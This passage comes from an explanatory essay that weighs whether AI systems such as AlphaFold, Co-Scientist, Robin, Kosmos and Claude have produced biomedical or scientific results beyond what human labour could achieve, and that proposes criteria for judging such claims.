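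Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and advise biologists to check important details by experiment. Predictions make that checking easier. An X-ray experiment loses part of the information needed to rebuild the structure. *AlphaFold two years on* explains that crystallographers can often recover it by starting from a similar model, and reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as starting models even where every known structure had failed.

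If a laboratory can crystallise a protein, people can get a better answer than AlphaFold's with a few months or years of work. They can't match the number of proteins AlphaFold covers, which is a difference in the scale of labour.

### Can people predict a structure from its sequence?

Laboratories measure instead of predicting. People have also tried to make the predictions themselves, and one attempt came close to testing whether large numbers of ordinary people could do so.

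In the 2000s David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used volunteers' home computers to predict protein structures, and a screen saver showed each protein folding. Baker recalls in *Protein designer David Baker* that volunteers wrote in to say they could do better than the computer. His group turned the program into Foldit, an online game in which players pull and twist a model of a protein.

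*Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* reports that Foldit attracted more than 57,000 players and that people outperformed computers at its folding tasks. They were competing against the computers of 2010. They also had a lot of help, since they could start from a rough model and see from the game's score whether each change was an improvement. This feedback made a huge search manageable, as partial credit did for the puzzles that a language model could not learn without it.

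Foldit players have since done well with experimental data. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* reports that a team of players built the most accurate structure in a contest against trained crystallographers, students and automatic programs. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* describes players improving structures that scientists had already published. But in both cases an experiment had shown the players roughly where the atoms were, so they were not predicting a protein's shape from its sequence alone.

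CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, is a better test of that. Expert teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, but difficult proteins remained intractable. Pooling effort was not enough to change this. *An analysis and evaluation of the WeFold collaborative for protein structure prediction* (Keasar, McGuffin and colleagues, 2018) examines a project that combined the methods of many groups in the 2014 and 2016 contests, before the breakthrough.

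*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that in 2018 the first version of AlphaFold scored 52.8 on the hardest proteins, against 36.6 for the next group. In 2020 a redesigned version scored 244.0 overall. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that the runner-up, Baker's group, scored 92.1. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best was 2.8 Å. Unaided people would have done worse than 2.8 Å, since the other teams used computers heavily and some used machine learning.

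AlphaFold's success combines three things that human labour can replace to very different degrees:

- **Calculation.** If the graphics processor does ten trillion operations a second, one structure takes about 6 × 10^14 of them. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 800 million person-years. Predicting a single protein by hand would take about as long as DeepMind's estimate for measuring all of them.
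- **Pattern recognition.** A protein of 384 amino acids has 73,536 pairs of positions. Experts knew that matching mutations suggest contact, and their programs used this clue. But no expert could weigh so many faint clues together and see the shape.
- **Experiments.** Other people had already measured the structures AlphaFold learned from, and the contest's organisers could score its predictions only because laboratories had measured the answers.

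Predicting the structures of difficult proteins from sequence is therefore a good candidate for a new capability. Experts had worked on it for decades, in teams and with software, and there was little sign that more of the same work would succeed. The claim holds only if people are not allowed to use a laboratory, and it would be weaker if they could write any software, since AlphaFold is software that people wrote.

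### How a model searches 10^130 proteins

Designing a protein means finding a sequence that performs a desired function. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. No amount of laboratory work could test them all, because making one molecule of each would take about 10^133 atoms, far more than the observable universe contains.

Researchers don't need to test every possible sequence, because the number of tests needed depends on the share of sequences that work. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 × 10^12 random proteins with 80 variable positions and looked for any that would stick to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They found four unrelated families that did, and estimated that about one random protein in 10^11 would. By the repeated-attempts formula, testing 3 × 10^11 proteins would give a 95% chance of finding one. Testing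 that many one at a time would be impractical, but a test tube can hold them all at once.

Laboratories can also improve a weak protein in stages. A chain of 100 amino acids has only 1,900 variants with one change, so scientists can test them all, keep the best and repeat. This method, *directed evolution*, earned Frances Arnold a Nobel Prize in 2018. It works less well when a protein needs several changes that do nothing on their own, because scientists then have to test combinations. There are about 1.8 million ways to make two changes at once, and far more ways to make three. Directed evolution also needs a starting protein that already has some of the desired activity.

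A learned model narrows the search by proposing only proteins that resemble ones that fold. RFdiffusion, which Baker's group published in 2023, learned to remove random noise that had been added to known protein structures. To design a protein that binds a chosen target, it starts with pure noise next to the target and removes it step by step until a plausible shape remains. A second program chooses a sequence for that shape, and laboratories make the protein only if AlphaFold predicts that the sequence will fold that way.

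Joseph Watson and colleagues in Baker's group reported that 19% of the RFdiffusion designs they tested bound their targets, about 100 times the rate for the group's earlier method, which was based on physical calculations. At 19%, testing about 15 designs gives a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with about 1,600 designs at the earlier rate. Laboratories can test thousands of designs at once, so in this case more experiments could have replaced the better model, although they would still have needed the older software.

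Foldit players can design proteins too. In 2019, Brian Koepnick and colleagues tested 146 of the players' designs and found that 56 folded into stable proteins. Designing a protein that folds is easier than designing one that binds a target, and the game's software again scored every change. Still, the results show that amateurs can design new proteins with the help of a good scoring program.

### Antibiotics from 36 million candidates

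Drug designers search among small molecules, which have far fewer atoms than proteins. In August 2025, James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in the journal *Cell* that it had used AI to design antibiotics against gonorrhoea and *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections. One kind of model generated molecules, and another, trained on laboratory tests of existing compounds, predicted which of the generated molecules would kill the bacteria. The group also discarded molecules that looked toxic or too similar to known antibiotics.

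| | Gonorrhoea | *S. aureus* |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates generated | about 7 million | about 29 million |
| Made and tested | 2 | 22 |
| Active against the bacteria | 1 | 6 |

The best compound for each infection also worked in mice. Neither has gone through trials in people, so nobody yet knows whether either will become a useful drug.

The difficulty of making the molecules was a serious limit. The researchers picked out about 80 candidates for gonorrhoea, but chemists could make only two of them. A model can generate millions of structures without providing a way to make any of them.

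Seven active compounds out of 24 is a high rate, but chemists might have found as many by making more compounds. If one in 100 similar molecules were active, they would need to make about 700 to find seven, which would take about 28 person-years at two weeks per molecule. A drug company could staff that work. If only one in 10,000 were active, the work would take 2,800 person-years, and probably no company would attempt it. The group had no comparison set of randomly chosen molecules, so its results do not show which rate is closer to the true one.

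### Rentosertib

One drug developed with AI has gone much further. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within three or four years. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein the drug should block and to design the drug.

To choose the target, the company's software combined patients' genetic and other data with scientific papers and trial reports, as *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains. It then filtered the results, for example by keeping only kinases, a type of protein for which chemists already know how to make drugs. TNIK, a kinase involved in scarring, came from the resulting short list. Another set of programs generated molecules that could bond with a particular point on TNIK and fill a deep pocket beside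 it, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

Zuojun Xu, who leads the drug's latest trial, says that nobody had linked the kinase TNIK to fibrosis before. Even if he is right, people could have found the link with a modest amount of labour. People, rather than the AI, chose to look among kinases, and humans have about 500 of them. If testing each one in scarred tissue took one person-year, testing them all would take about 500 person-years.

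*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a drug candidate, which then passed a first safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers. The next trial, a phase 2a study, again mainly tested safety, with 71 patients receiving either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the results for lung capacity, measured as the amount of air a patient could breathe out after a full breath.

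| | Highest dose (60 mg once a day) | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 18 | 17 |
| Average change in lung capacity | +98.4 ml | −20.3 ml |
| 95% confidence interval | 10.9 to 185.9 ml | −116.1 to 75.6 ml |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 7 | 3 |

The groups differ by about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true difference between about −10 and 250 ml, so chance could still explain it. Chance might also explain the higher number of serious adverse events. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review of research on lung scarring, treats the drug's benefit as unconfirmed, but notes that some blood markers of scarring also fell, which is a little more evidence that the drug has an effect.

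### Later trials

On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. It plans to treat 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks, and to measure how quickly their lung capacity declines. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial, even if all goes well.

Zasocitinib, another drug that the press describes as AI-designed, is further along in development. The Japanese company Takeda is developing it to treat psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials with a total of 1,801 patients, 76% and 71% of those on the drug had at least a 75% improvement after 16 weeks, compared with 12% on a placebo in each trial. In a further trial, the drug completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the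 rate for an existing pill, Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The US drug regulator should decide whether to approve it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

These are the best clinical results for any drug credited to AI, but zasocitinib fits that label only loosely. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger, a software company whose programs rely heavily on simulating the physics of molecules. People also already knew the target, because Sotyktu, an earlier successful drug, blocks the same protein. Chemists might have found a better molecule by making more variants. The trials show that zasocitinib works well, but they don't rule out that people could have designed it without AI.

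### Why patients and cells set the pace

Rentosertib's history shows that faster design can speed up only a small part of drug development. Insilico took 30 months from the start of its search to the end of the first safety trials, and approval will come at least 36 months after phase 3 began. Even without phase 2, that is 66 months, and search and design took 18 of them. If a perfect AI system had done that work instantly, the other 48 months would still have been necessary, so by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, the whole process would have been less than 1.4 times as fast.

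Much of the remaining time goes to steps that must be done in order. Researchers test a drug in animals before people, and in a few people before many, because each stage might reveal a danger. They also need the results of one stage to choose the dose for the next. They would still have to wait for these results even if an AI system proposed the drug in a second.

The pace of the disease limits how short a trial can be. Following 16,640 patients for one week gives the same 320 patient-years of observation as following 320 patients for 52 weeks, but a week is far too short to show whether a drug slows a decline that takes years. Adding centres can speed up recruitment, but not the growth of scar tissue. Laboratory biology has similar but shorter waits, since cells take time to divide, infected mice to recover and crystals to form.

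AI could save more time by preventing failures than by speeding up design. Most drugs that enter trials are never approved, and a company that fails in phase 2 may have to start again with another molecule. If a model could predict which drugs would fail, companies could avoid whole series of trials. However, AJMC reports that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs, although few had got that far by 2025. Insilico chose nine new candidates in the first eight months of 2026, and each will need its own trials. Even if the company finds enough patients to run those trials side by side, it will be years before anyone knows whether the nine were better choices than experienced chemists would have made.

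## Have AI systems found biomedical ideas that researchers would have missed?

Experiments take so much time and material that biologists can test only a small share of possible ideas. Systems built on language models now read papers or search data and suggest what to test. When such a system suggests a good idea that no person has published, people may have been unable to think of it, or nobody with the right knowledge may have looked. Researchers knew of ideas missed for the second reason long before language models existed.

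### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. In this condition small blood vessels close up in the cold, and the fingers and toes turn white and numb.

Swanson had worked from published papers and done no experiments. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped easily, and blood vessels that tightened too much. Papers on fish oil, by other researchers, reported that it made blood thinner, reduced clumping and relaxed blood vessels. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson found none that suggested fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

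If one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C, then A may affect C, even if nobody has studied A and C together. In 1988 Swanson used this method again to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine. In a 32-patient trial published in 1989, fish oil delayed the closing of blood vessels in the cold, but only in patients whose Raynaud's syndrome had no underlying disease.

This kind of search is a matter of labour. If 5,000 diseases and 5,000 substances each had their own papers, checking all 25 million pairs at an hour per pair would take 12,500 person-years, but checking every substance against one disease would take only 2.5 person-years. Deciding which connections matter is harder, because many substances affect the blood in some way and most of them don't help with Raynaud's syndrome.

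### How DNA elements spread between bacteria

Google's Co-Scientist carries out a much broader search of this kind. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a team of agents running on the language model Gemini. Some agents read papers and propose hypotheses, others criticise the hypotheses, and others compare them in pairs, as in a tournament. The system then revises the best hypotheses and repeats the process.

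José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London gave the AI system a question about cf-PICIs that their group had already answered but not published. cf-PICIs are pieces of DNA that sit in the chromosomes of bacteria and can carry genes from one bacterium to another. They spread with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own shell to travel in but needs a phage's tail to attach to the next bacterium. Most tails fit only a few kinds of bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same cf-PICIs turn up in several species.

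The researchers gave the system a short summary of the background and some earlier papers. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages, which lets them enter more species. The group's experiments had already shown this. Penadés told the BBC that the system took two days to do what had taken his team years, and that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google told him it did not.

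New Scientist reported in March 2025 that a paper Penadés's group had published in 2023, and had given to the system, already said that cf-PICIs steal tails from phages. At that time the group assumed that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages in the same cell, and the missing step was to drop that assumption. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

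So this connection was like Swanson's, and it was short. An expert told to question where the tails come from would probably have needed few further hints. Comparing the system's two days with the group's several years is also misleading, because the group spent much of that time on experiments and the system did none. The hypothesis would still have been valuable at the start, since Penadés thought it could have saved his group years of work.

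*A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026) compares several ways of using AI in research. It calls the bacterial study particularly transparent and notes that some of the system's other hypotheses opened new lines of research. Those hypotheses could be better evidence of originality than the famous one, because the group had not already thought of them.

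Gottweis and colleagues also tried to compare Co-Scientist with experts directly. Seven biomedical researchers set 15 difficult problems and wrote down their best guesses at the answers. After enough computation, Co-Scientist's hypotheses ranked above the experts' guesses in the system's own tournament. That ranking reflects the system's own assessments and doesn't show which hypotheses were true. In a separate test on 11 problems, experts who did not know which system had written each hypothesis rated Co-Scientist's as the most novel, but they compared them only with hypotheses from other AI systems.

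The system's other biomedical results have had a mixed reception. When asked which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it produced a long list. Experts chose drugs from the list, and some of these killed cancer cells in the laboratory. For liver fibrosis, the system proposed new targets for treatment, and drugs acting on them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. Steven O'Reilly, a researcher at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that these drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

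### A repeated pattern beside a known enzyme

The discovery Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 began with a much less specific question. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of what cells usually do. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the scientists' guidance as "only high-level direction".

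The agents worked for 21 hours. They started from databases containing 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, preprint). They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the best 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*).

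While reading raw DNA, one agent found a repeating pattern of about 200 letters next to an unusual reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The enzyme, the repeats and a neighbouring gene make up the system that Anthropic calls ART. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, a defence system in which bacteria store pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences. Biologists have turned CRISPR into a tool for editing genes.

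People did the laboratory work and found that during infection the phage turns the repeats into a series of distinct short RNAs. That suggests the repeats have a function, but nobody knows what it is. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that the experiments had not shown whether the RNAs interact with the enzyme. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went well beyond this evidence when he wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism.

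Diario TI reports that a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology had already described part of the system, namely the enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it in a giant phage called MarsHill. Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme was known. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company said Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of one system.

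Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that his unpublished doctoral research contains "essentially the same finding". In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says his team identified the sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons". He considers them retrons, known bacterial systems in which a reverse transcriptase makes DNA from an RNA template, and says they are nothing like CRISPR. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he also told The New York Times his group had found the associated RNAs more than a year earlier, using the same experimental data that Claude later found.

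### Did the answer leak?

Mestre had used Claude heavily during his research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with the model. According to elDiarioAR, Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

He says the match may have arisen because information about his work reached the model through training, or because Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and guided the search more, than the word "autonomous" suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more likely and says he has no proof of the first. According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing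 ART.

A third possibility is that both groups found the same pattern independently, since the DNA sequences were public and repeats of this kind are visible to anyone who looks at the right stretch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford University team had separately described a comparable but distinct system, so several people were evidently working in the same area.

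Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence that Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA rather than by recalling an answer. Their session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats as it read, and they traced this behaviour to internal signals in Mythos 5, the version of Claude they used, that respond to repeated sequences. Its training text could still have made the model more inclined to treat such a pattern as important, or the prompt and the choice of databases could have pointed it in a useful direction.

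Prior human findings can contaminate a biomedical result in more ways than a mathematical one. These findings may be in the training data, in papers the system finds during the run, or in the question itself, since a biologist who asks about one enzyme family has already discarded thousands of others. Experts can also add knowledge at the end by choosing which of 20 reports to test experimentally. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts in the subject.

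This dispute matters a great deal for credit and for researchers' trust in AI companies, but much less for whether people could have made the discovery. If Mestre's account is right, people had already made it, so even the historical reading is true. If his finding turns out to differ from Anthropic's, people could still have done the search with a small amount of labor. Anthropic itself estimated that this kind of analysis takes an experienced scientist weeks to months. At ten minutes each, examining the 3,500 candidates would take one person about three and a half months, and examining all 200,000 enzymes would take about 17 person-years.

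Yoon and colleagues similarly say that ordinary software misses anything unexpected because it sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, while a human expert can notice the unexpected but cannot look through billions of sequences. Finkelstein thinks AI is good at this "grunt work", in which students would become tired or bored before they found anything. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the agents did a little more than that, because they had to use their own judgement about what was interesting. But an expert could have made the same judgement after seeing the same stretch of DNA.

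### An old drug for a different eye disease

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that proposes experiments and interprets their results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and Chang (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The system could search the literature and analyse data, while people carried out the experiments.

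Robin first looked for a process in the eye that a drug might improve. It chose phagocytosis, in which cells behind the retina swallow and break down worn-out parts of the light-sensing cells. It then suggested existing drugs to try. One of the first to work in laboratory cells blocked a protein called ROCK. Robin analysed the results, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and suggested more drugs, including another ROCK inhibitor, ripasudil, which also increased phagocytosis in the cells.

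Ghareeb and Chang state that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Even if that is true, earlier work had come close. Doctors in Japan had used ripasudil for glaucoma, another eye disease, since 2014. In 2015 Souska Zandi and colleagues suggested blocking a form of ROCK in macular degeneration, though they were studying immune cells and the abnormal blood vessel growth that occurs in the "wet" form of the disease.

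Once researchers had decided to measure phagocytosis, they could also have tested every approved drug instead of relying on the idea. Testing 2,000 drugs at one working day each would take one person about eight years, and laboratories with robots do such screens far faster. Robin's choice of phagocytosis is harder to replace with laboratory work, but biologists already knew that the process declines in the disease.

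Ghareeb and Chang call ripasudil a "novel treatment" for dry macular degeneration, although they had tested it only in cells. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) discusses Robin and Co-Scientist and warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery. Until patients with the disease have taken ripasudil in a controlled trial, nobody can tell whether researchers had missed an effective treatment or had not tried a drug that doesn't work.

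### Six months of research in one run

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released a more ambitious system called Kosmos in November 2025. A user gives it a dataset and a broad research goal. For up to 12 hours, many agents analyse the data and read papers in parallel, and record what they learn in a shared store that guides the next cycle. In a typical run, the agents read about 1,500 papers and write about 42,000 lines of code.

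Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, presented seven discoveries. Three matched findings that people had already made but that Kosmos had not looked up. One of these was about how cooling affects the brains of mice. Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brain tissue and concluded that the main change was in how cells make and recycle nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The researchers who had made the measurements had reached the same conclusion in a manuscript they had not yet published.

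The developers describe the other four as new contributions. One concerns why ageing affects the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages early. Kosmos received data on gene activity in mice and found that some nerve cells there make less use of their flippase genes with age. Flippases are proteins that keep certain fats on the inside of the cell's outer membrane. Kosmos suggested that the fats might then appear on the outside, where they could signal immune cells to destroy the cell. Data from human brains showed a similar decline in flippase gene activity, but that does not establish that immune cells destroy the nerve cells for this reason.

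Edison's best-known claim is that one run does about six months of a scientist's work. The company asked collaborating scientists how long the work would have taken them and averaged their answers. The estimate depends on the scientists' memory and judgement, and they had already seen the results.

The developers checked it with a simple calculation, allowing 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each data analysis. Reading 1,500 papers would take 375 hours and running about 166 analyses would take 332, for a total of about 707 hours, or just over four months of 40-hour weeks. But this counts everything Kosmos does, and a person would not need to do all of it. An expert would ignore most of the 1,500 papers, and the company admits that Kosmos often pursues patterns that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

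The output also contains many mistakes. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports.

| Type of statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Interpretations, the nearest thing to new ideas, were the least reliable. They made up only about a fifth of the sample, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Anyone relying on a report has to repeat some of the work, and the six-month figure doesn't include that time.

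Even taken at face value, Edison's claim makes Kosmos an example of scale of labour. If one scientist could do the work of a run in six months, then n is one and t is six months, which any university department could afford.

### Immune cells, nanobodies and a cancer drug

Other systems have produced similar results. In November 2025 OpenAI reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had asked GPT-5 to explain a puzzling change in human immune cells. He gave it an unpublished chart, and within minutes the model proposed a likely mechanism and an experiment to test it. Unutmaz's laboratory had spent months on the problem and had already done such an experiment, which supported the explanation.

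A group led by James Zou at Stanford built the Virtual Lab, in which AI agents take the roles of a lead scientist and specialists and hold meetings. The group asked the agents for nanobodies (small antibodies) that would bind newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose to modify four existing nanobodies using a combination of existing programs. People then made and tested 92 designs, and two bound newer variants well. In Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’*, John Pak, whose team took part in the study, calls the plan "quite creative" but also very reasonable. His comment suggests that an expert could easily follow the reasoning, and perhaps could have produced it.

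In October 2025, researchers at Google and Yale University reported using a language model to search for a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. They used the model, which was trained on the gene activity of individual cells, to predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without the signal. The model identified silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2, as a candidate. In laboratory cells, combining silmitasertib with a low dose of the signal produced about 50% more of the markers that make cells visible to the immune system. The researchers found no earlier report of this effect, but a laboratory could have tested all the drugs under both conditions without the model's predictions, in about 8,000 experiments.

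### Were these ideas missed or only neglected?

The cf-PICI hypothesis, the immune-cell mechanism and three of Kosmos's seven discoveries all matched human findings that were unpublished or, for some of the Kosmos results, available only as preprints. Such matches are evidence that a system can reach a correct answer by reasoning, as long as the answer was not in its training data. They are also evidence that people can reach the same answer, so a test that checks a system's answers against human findings cannot identify an idea beyond human ability.

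The cases in which AI systems and researchers reach the same answer are a biased sample. Researchers test AI systems on questions they have already answered because they can check the results immediately. Testing a proposal that nobody has made before takes months of experiments, and many such proposals are never tested. The known successes may therefore make AI systems look more similar to human researchers, or more reliable, than they are.

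The fact that nobody had an idea before an AI system proposed it is weak evidence of a new capability. There are thousands of approved drugs and thousands of diseases, so there are millions of possible pairings, and nobody has seriously considered most of them. A system that picks a pairing at random will usually pick one that is absent from the literature. The idea would be stronger evidence if it proved correct and many well-equipped people had been looking for it.

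The search for a treatment for dry macular degeneration partly meets the second condition, since companies had spent decades on it. But much of that effort went into the complement system, a part of the immune system, and led to the approval of two drugs in 2023 for an advanced stage of the disease. Fewer people were looking for ways to improve phagocytosis. As with the unit distance conjecture, one approach can remain almost unexplored despite a large total effort.

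In nearly all these cases, the people who tested an AI system's idea had also helped build the system or write the paper describing it. Penadés and Costa did their experiments before they used Co-Scientist, which makes their finding about bacteria unusually trustworthy, but they also co-wrote Google's paper. ART is easier for outsiders to check, because any laboratory with the phage can test whether the enzyme is active and whether it uses the short RNAs. Mestre's group may already have some of the answers in its unpublished data.

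## What would show that no human team could have produced a result?

Of the cases so far, only the protein-structure contest had people and an AI system work on the same problems under the same conditions. In the other cases, claims about what people could have done are estimates like Wood's. Mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have suggested seven criteria that might settle the question more directly, but each gives the wrong answer in at least one known case.

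### Years of human failure

Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective, lists four features that made the unit distance disproof seem different in kind from earlier AI results. One is that people had already worked on the problem and failed. The resulting criterion is that *long, concentrated human effort failed first*. Applying it would require adding up the person-years spent on each approach to the problem, not just the total.

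Fermat's last theorem would have met this criterion in early 1993, after more than 350 years of failed attempts. Later that year Andrew Wiles announced a proof after seven years of work, and he repaired a gap in it the following year. Most of the failed attempts were made before 1986, when Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, so they were poor evidence of what people could do once they knew that.

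No finite number of failures can prove that success is impossible. By the repeated-attempts formula, if people have spent N person-years on a problem without solving it, the chance that one more person-year would solve it is probably below about 3/N. A new team that works for B person-years then has a chance of success below about 3B/N. To show that the team's chance is under 5%, people must already have spent about 60 times as many person-years without success as the team would spend.

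Ruling out success by 50 mathematicians working for 20 years would take 60,000 person-years of failed attempts, or 60 times the rough estimate of the work that went into classifying the finite simple groups. Past failure can therefore rule out only efforts much smaller than those people have already made. It rules out even less when attempts overlap, as they do in practice, and a new team may know something that earlier ones did not.

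### Beating a stated number of experts

One possible criterion, based on Ngo's (t,n)-AGI, is that the result beats what a stated number of experts can do in a stated time. Testing this means hiring that many experts for that long.

A laptop can meet this criterion by doing arithmetic. It can add a billion numbers in about a second, which would take people about 700 person-years at five seconds per addition. The laptop would therefore outdo 600 accountants working for a year, but only by doing more of the same work.

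A more useful test is how the human result changes as the team grows. Twice as many accountants would finish a long sum in about half the time. If doubling the number of mathematicians doesn't improve their chance of proving a theorem, they probably lack something other than labour.

### Concepts that people did not have

Some researchers would look for *a concept absent from earlier human work*. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes induction, which finds patterns in data, from deduction, which works out consequences, and abduction, which invents an explanation. He argues that AI has mastered induction and is getting good at deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. His main example of abduction is general relativity, which Einstein reached with very little observational data.

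*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument using the example of the physicist Max Planck. In 1900, Planck assumed that matter and light exchange energy only in fixed amounts of hν, where h is a constant and ν is the light's frequency. Classical mechanics could not accommodate this assumption, so Planck had to change the set of possible explanations rather than just search the existing ones.

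A new concept can also save an enormous amount of labour. In *The Second Machine Turn*, Asvin G. (2025) considers a proof of 20 steps with 100 options at each, which gives 10^40 possible routes, more than any workforce could try. The right definitions might reduce the proof to about ten larger moves, each needing only a small search, so a few people who had them might find it.

Specialists would apply the criterion by listing the ideas in an AI system's argument and looking for each one in earlier work. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) makes a broader comparison between public accounts of AI research on 11 problems and what mathematicians had written about the same problems. The AI accounts mostly described settling problems and recombining ideas, while the mathematicians' papers more often explained methods, their limits and what to study next. The difference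 may partly reflect what AI companies choose to publish.

A result's novelty does not show that no human team could have produced it. No earlier human work contained Planck's assumption, yet a human made it. Novelty is also easy to produce, since a simple program can define a million new mathematical objects in a minute, nearly all of them useless.

A more demanding criterion is that *experts cannot learn the idea even when taught it*. This would be evidence of what McGinn calls cognitive closure. The study in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero is a small model for the test. A better version would randomly assign many experts to study either the AI's idea or something equally demanding, then test both groups on new problems that depend on the idea. Even then, a failure to learn might only mean that the lessons were bad or too short.

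The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan would have met this criterion. He worked with G. H. Hardy at Cambridge from 1914 to 1919 and produced remarkable formulas, many of which Hardy could prove once he had seen them. But neither Hardy nor anyone else learned to find formulas the way Ramanujan did.

### Results that stay too long, or have no theory

Tymoczko's worry about unreadable proofs suggests the criterion that *the shortest known proof remains too long or intricate for people to follow after serious attempts to simplify it*. The attempts matter because a first proof can sometimes be shortened quickly, as the Riemann proof was. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Tao's description of the last stage of work on a theorem, when it receives "its right proof rather than its first proof". A foundation could test the criterion by offering prizes for shorter proofs and recording the best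 length each year. If the length stopped falling for decades, that would be some evidence that the result met the criterion, though someone might still find a shorter proof later.

Even a proof that nobody ever shortens may take little more than computing power to produce. Three researchers produced the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples with ordinary software, yet it will meet this criterion if nobody ever shortens it.

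The corresponding criterion in biomedicine is *reliable prediction or control that continues without any theory that people can state*. Kohli (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls AlphaFold an application of "machine intuition". To test it, laboratories would keep checking a system's predictions against new experiments while other researchers looked for a rule that predicted equally well.

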